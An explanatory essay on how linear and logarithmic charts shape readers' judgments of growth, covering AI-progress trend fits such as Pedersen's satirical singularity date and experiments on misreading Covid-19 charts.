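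In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that, judging by public models alone, one could instead argue that scores made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate. A line fitted through a jump is steeper than the trend on either side of it, so a jump can look like faster growth. The distinction matters because the old rate resumes after a jump. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the single jump. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

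Epoch placed its break less than two years before its data ended, and METR's comparison begins a year before its data ended. Repeated acceleration would produce recent breaks like these, but analysts would also find them if they tended to read new trends into the latest few points. Scores from models released after October 2026 will be a fairer test of METR's estimate.

### Pedersen's date for the singularity

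In early 2026 Cam Pedersen published *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a satirical forecast that comes with a countdown accurate to the millisecond. He took five measures of AI progress and fitted a hyperbola to each:

y = k / (t_s − t) + c

Here t_s is the singular date, and k and c are constants. If t_s is very far in the future, the part of the curve that covers the data is almost straight. Data that follow a straight line have no best singular date, because the fit keeps improving as the date moves later. A computer search will return the latest date in its range.

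Four of the five measures had no best date. Scores on a general knowledge test, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model and the intervals between major releases fitted a straight line better. The fourth, the share of code written by AI, had only two data points, so every date fitted it perfectly. Only the fifth, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI over the previous twelve months, had a best date, a Tuesday in 2034. Pedersen concluded that people were "freaking out" at an accelerating rate, although machines were improving steadily.

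The joke about constant improvement depends partly on the axes. Pedersen took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting the curve, so a straight line means exponential growth in that measure. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so they have to level off however much the models improve.

Nor does the best date for the paper count show that its growth is hyperbolic, because Pedersen compared the hyperbola with a straight line and not with an exponential. One way to compare the bend in two curves is to divide the rate at which the slope changes by the slope itself. For an exponential with growth rate r, the result is always r. For Pedersen's hyperbola, it is 2 / (t_s − t). The two curves bend equally when

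t_s − t = 2 / r

A hyperbola fitted to exponential data will therefore have its singularity roughly 2/r years after the middle of the data. For steady growth of 22% a year, r is about 0.2, so the singularity falls about ten years after the middle. Each extra year of data makes the middle, and so the supposed singularity, about half a year later.

After a reader found errors in three of the test scores, Pedersen corrected them and reran the fit. The date stayed the same to the millisecond because the test scores had never influenced it.

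## How readers understand linear and logarithmic charts

A straight line on a semi-log chart means a constant percentage growth rate, but readers who overlook the labels on the vertical axis will take it to mean equal gains every year. When a quantity grows 2% a year from 1 to about 380, the yearly gain rises from 0.02 to about 7.5. Whether a chart makes the present look exceptional depends partly on how people read it. Many of the experiments on how people read these charts come from the Covid-19 pandemic, when newspapers regularly plotted cases and deaths on both linear and logarithmic axes.

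### Reading a chart of Covid-19 deaths

Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed 2,074 American adults a chart of total Covid-19 deaths in the United States from mid-February to 18 April 2020 (*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). About half, chosen at random, saw a linear axis and the rest a logarithmic one. In one question, the researchers asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. According to the team's blog post, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), 84% of those who saw the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one.

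Guessing between the two periods would give about 50% correct answers, so many people with the logarithmic chart probably made the same mistake. More people died in the second period, but the percentage growth rate was lower, so the line on the logarithmic chart was flatter. Anyone who took a flatter line to mean fewer new deaths would have chosen the first period. Prior knowledge of the pandemic does not explain the difference between the groups, because a similar question about an invented disease produced an even wider gap. The paper's regression results imply that 92% of the linear group and only 10% of the logarithmic group answered that question correctly.

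The team also asked for a forecast of total deaths one week ahead. The actual total rose from 39,014 on 18 April to 54,256 on 25 April. The average forecast was 63,429 with the linear chart and 71,250 with the logarithmic chart, and the logarithmic figure implies more than twice the actual increase. About 53% of the linear group and 64% of the logarithmic group gave forecasts outside the 99% range of a standard statistical model. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

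A reader of the blog post objected that the questions favoured the linear chart, because they asked people to judge amounts over a single week. The logarithmic chart also had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000, where much of the recent line lay. The reader suspected that the logarithmic chart would work better for other questions, such as whether changes in behaviour had slowed transmission. Romano and colleagues conceded that they could not rule this out, but said they had taken the chart from a popular website to keep the test realistic. The experiment therefore shows that many people misread amounts on a logarithmic axis, but leaves open how well they judge growth rates.

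### Whether the scale changes opinions

People can misread a chart without changing their views on policy. For *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (2020), Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Canadians between 3 and 5 April 2020. One group saw total Canadian cases on a linear axis, another saw them on a logarithmic axis, and a control group saw no chart. The groups gave essentially the same answers about how strongly they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected nearly everyone to return to work.

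Sevi and colleagues suggested that people may already have held firm opinions, or may have seen so many charts of both kinds that one more made no difference. Support was also close to its maximum, with 54% of respondents rating theirs 10 out of 10, so a more alarming chart could not have raised it much. The survey did not test whether people understood the charts.

Romano and colleagues, by contrast, reported effects on worry and on several policy views. But most of these effects appear only after statistical adjustments, not in a simple comparison of the two groups. The table gives the p-value for each comparison, the probability of a difference at least that large if the scale had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

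| Question | Simple comparison | With all adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about the health crisis | 0.081 | 0.038 |
| Support for closing businesses | 0.621 | 0.012 |
| Days until businesses should reopen | 0.464 | 0.037 |
| Willingness to wear a mask | 0.970 | 0.029 |
| Support for a tax to pay for masks | 0.780 | 0.046 |

The adjusted results are hard to trust because they adjust for people's answers to the comprehension questions, which the scale had affected. For example, nearly everyone in the linear group answered the question about the invented disease correctly, but only a tenth of the logarithmic group did, and those people were probably unusually good at reading charts. Comparing people who gave the same answer therefore undoes the benefit of assigning the charts at random. Without the adjustments, the linear group wanted businesses to stay closed only 2.3 days longer than the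 logarithmic group, whose average was 65 days.

The American and Canadian results therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Neither gives good evidence that the scale changed views on policy, though the American experiment gives strong evidence that it changed comprehension. However, Ryan and Evers (2020), in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, found that people who saw logarithmic charts considered Covid-19 less dangerous and were less supportive of measures against it. Education reduced these effects but did not remove them.

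### Underestimating exponential growth

People tend to underestimate exponential growth even when the axis is familiar. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria found this error with both numbers and graphs in a 1975 paper that is a standard source on the subject. Experience with growth processes did not reduce the error, and later papers disagree about whether instruction did. *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data* (Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas, 2024) says that instruction reduced the error, while *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) lists the 1975 paper among the unsuccessful attempts to reduce it.

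Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots by pointing to a position or giving a number. People extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy. The results fitted a model in which people sometimes mistake an exponential for a quadratic curve, whose gains grow by a fixed amount at each step. For example, a quantity that doubles at each step, from 1 to 2 to 4, reaches 64 four steps later. A quadratic through the same three points reaches only 22, and a straight line through the last two reaches 12.

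The error was smaller on a logarithmic axis, where readers only have to extend a straight line. It was also smaller among people who knew more mathematics and on charts that showed a curve without noise.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found a similar benefit from logarithmic axes. In April 2020 they showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of several imaginary epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The vertical axis was linear or logarithmic and ended at either 1,000 or 10,000. People underestimated most on the linear axis that ended at 10,000, which squeezed the outbreak into the bottom tenth of the chart. Changing the range did not affect estimates on the logarithmic axis. Long-run linear charts squeeze early economic growth in the same way.

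The logarithmic axis had a clear advantage for the two slowest epidemics, which grew by an average of 31% and 34% a day, but for the three faster ones it was generally no better than a linear axis with a suitable range. The volunteers had been briefed on logarithmic scales and were recruited through social media, so they may not represent the general public.

In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) warns against relying blindly on the older research into how people extrapolate exponential growth, and reviews a much-cited early study as an example of flawed work. The newer experiments therefore matter as independent evidence that the error exists.

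### Describing a chart and predicting from it

Logarithmic axes improved forecasts in two of these experiments and made them worse in Romano's. One likely reason is that the experiments involved different amounts of growth. American deaths rose by 39% in the week of Romano's forecast, while cases in Hutzler's imaginary epidemics grew at least sevenfold in ten days. A reader can extend a linear chart by eye to cover a 39% rise, but a sevenfold rise takes the curve far above the top of the chart.

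*Is my visualization better than yours?* reports a direct test of whether the better scale depends on the task. The researchers recruited 99 students in Vilnius, about half studying foreign languages and half computer science, and analysed the answers of 95. The charts showed invented Covid-19 case numbers for Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland. The first three questions in the table asked students to describe the chart, and the last asked for a prediction.

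| Question | Correct, linear axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which interval did Spain's daily cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

In the first question, the point lay halfway between the labels for 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis. Its value was therefore √(100 × 1,000), or about 316, and the correct option was 300. Many students chose 500, the answer for a linear axis. Their field of study made no significant difference.

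The students also predicted the number of Czech cases on day 10. Those with the linear chart guessed too low, and those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high. A logarithmic axis therefore helps people see that one outbreak is following the path of another, but it does not ensure that they predict case numbers accurately.

Readers of long-run growth charts also need to notice whether the growth rate has changed. In March 2022, Robinson and colleagues tested a related skill by showing 311 people grids of 20 small charts and asking which chart looked most different. One curve bent more or less sharply than the other 19, so a random guess would be right 5% of the time. People found it in 47% of trials with linear axes and 65% with logarithmic axes.

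However, a moderately curved line among nearly straight ones was easier to find on the linear axis, because the logarithmic axis straightened the target and bent the others. People generally find a curve among straight lines more easily than a straight line among curves. A break in growth may therefore be easiest to see on a chart where the earlier trend is straight, which for steady exponential growth is a semi-log chart. The test only measured whether people could see a difference in shape, not whether they understood what it meant.

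### Scientists and log-log charts

Log-log charts, like those of Deevey, Roodman and Kurzweil, are difficult even for scientists to read. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America for *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (2018) and received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. On their overall measure, 93% of respondents interpreted charts correctly when both axes were linear, but only 56% did when both were logarithmic. On one question, the figures were 86% and 9%. The ecologists had probably seen logarithmic axes in their work, since 22% of the papers that the journal *Ecology* published in 2015 had at least one.

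In one question, people compared how steeply rabbit and chipmunk populations changed with distance. On linear axes, most saw that one population changed faster over short distances and the other over longer ones. On log-log axes, most wrongly concluded that the rabbit population always changed less steeply. They read the slope on the chart as the change per metre, when it shows the percentage change in population for each 1% change in distance.

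In *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, his account of the project, Menge reports that age and career stage made no difference, and that people's confidence was unrelated to their understanding. A referee who recommended rejecting an early version of the paper had misread its logarithmic axes, thinking that distances of 1 to 100 metres ran up to 10^100 metres. The survey went to about 8,000 addresses and roughly one person in eight responded, so the respondents may not be typical.

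### Applying the results to long-run growth

Most of these experiments used a few weeks of real or imaginary epidemic data, and none asked people about centuries of economic growth or whether the present is exceptional. If people read long-run charts as they read Covid-19 charts, a semi-log chart would lead them to underestimate how much more the world adds to its output each year than it once did. A linear chart would show that increase clearly, but people could mistake steady percentage growth for a recent take-off.

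The effect on opinions could also be larger for long-run growth charts. Canadians in April 2020 had firm views about the pandemic and had seen many charts of it. Few people have firm views about world output since 10,000 BCE, so a single chart may shape their impression more. But Romano's participants had reason to care about deaths in their own country, and people with less interest in a chart may pay it little attention and soon forget it.

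Menge and colleagues tested a logarithmic axis for distance but not for time, so their results don't show whether readers of a log-log chart of history, such as Kurzweil's chart of milestones, would notice the effect of moving its anchor date.

### The argument over ratio charts

The economist Irving Fisher promoted charts with logarithmic axes in 1917, calling them "ratio charts". According to Romano and colleagues, he claimed that for anyone accustomed to such a chart, "it never misleads." They reply that even specialised scientists don't get used to it. A physicist commenting on their post found it impossible to believe that specialists could not fully understand a semi-log chart. Menge's survey shows that years of scientific training are not enough to prevent mistakes on log-log charts, but it did not test semi-log charts, so it cannot settle this disagreement.

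Economists still commonly use logarithmic axes for growth. The economist Menzie Chinn defended the practice in *Per Capita GDP Doing Just Fine, Linearly, since 1947*, a December 2021 post on his blog Econbrowser that plotted American output per person on both scales. He was answering a reader, Steven Kopits, who thought that log scales "are to be avoided for all but professional audiences" because people so easily misinterpret them.

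Chinn fitted a straight line to the linear chart and got an upward trend with a t-statistic of about 60, far above the usual threshold of 2. This shows that income rose, but not that it rose by a fixed amount each quarter. He argued that a linear axis suits a quantity that grows by constant amounts, and a logarithmic axis suits one that typically grows at a constant rate.

A commenter on the post explained that average income seems to have risen steadily on the linear chart, but the logarithmic chart shows that its growth has gradually slowed. If income rises in a straight line on a linear axis, its percentage growth rate will have fallen to a quarter of what it was by the time income has quadrupled. The best reason to use a logarithmic axis is that it shows such changes in the growth rate correctly.

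The best reason to use a linear axis is that it shows amounts correctly and most people can read it. Another commenter told Chinn that logarithmic scales only confuse 85% of the population. Chinn replied that he hoped his readers had a different educational background, and noted that the labels on a logarithmic axis still give the actual values. But over half of the students in Vilnius misread a point that fell between two labels on a labeled logarithmic axis.

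Perceptual Edge's *Logarithmic Confusion* argues that logarithmic charts suit only audiences trained to think in logarithms. People might picture a 1,000-mile drive as ten stretches of 100 miles, but are unlikely to picture it as stretches of 1, 9, 90 and 900 miles. The argument works well for journeys, where distances add up, but is less persuasive for economic growth, where each year's gain builds on the last and a percentage is often the more useful measure.

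Both sides are partly right, because one is usually thinking of amounts and the other of growth rates. The claim that the present is exceptional is often about both amounts and growth rates.

### Ways to make the charts easier to read

One way to reduce misreading is to print both linear and logarithmic versions, as CORE does with its income chart. Romano and colleagues recommend either a linear chart or both scales together. They considered testing the combination but chose to have larger groups instead, and they expected people to rely on the linear version. If they were right, printing both would prevent some misreadings of amounts, but readers would not learn to read growth rates.

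Interactive charts can offer a switch between scales instead. This saves space, but readers who never use it see only the default scale, and those who do have to remember one version while looking at the other. None of the experiments described here tested a switch.

They did not test a chart of growth rates either. Such a chart puts the rate itself on a linear axis, so 4% is twice as high as 2% and readers do not need to interpret a slope. It would show at a glance that the growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s. But it does not show levels, and for ancient history it can show only averages over centuries or millennia. Like charts of growth against the size of the economy, it also tends to be noisier than a chart of the total.

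In an experiment reported in *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), participants given doubling times underestimated exponential growth much less than those given growth rates. Growth of 2% a year over 175 years shows why. People who add up the percentages get a rise of 350%, to 4.5 times the starting quantity, while people who know that it doubles every 35 years can count five doublings and get the correct answer, 32 times. Labels on a semi-log chart could give the doubling time for each stretch of the line, though the experiment did not test chart labels.

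Even then, some errors remained. When Schonger and Sele asked a question that involved choosing between different growth rates, the answers were more biased than the earlier results suggested. Their participants were highly educated and knew that people tend to underestimate exponential growth.

More labels and a short lesson also seem to help. The researchers in Vilnius showed their students two explanatory slides, added labels and gridlines to the charts, and repeated the questions. With the logarithmic chart, the share who correctly identified when Spain's cases rose more went from 42% to 96% among computer science students and to 73% among language students. With the linear chart, correct answers about the future path of Czech cases rose from 61% to 93%. But no group answered twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The students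 also received the lesson and the labels together, so the experiment cannot show how much each helped.

Other designs may avoid some of the difficulty. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) compares a logarithmic scale with three alternatives for data that cover a very large range. People estimated ratios more accurately with two of the alternatives, even though ratios should be the logarithmic scale's strength. One divides the chart into separate panels, and the other is based on the exponent and leading digits of each number. People's confidence with numbers and familiarity with logarithms had little or no relationship to how well they did. Estimating the ratio between two values is simpler than judging whether growth has changed over thousands of years, so these designs would need a separate test on long-run series.
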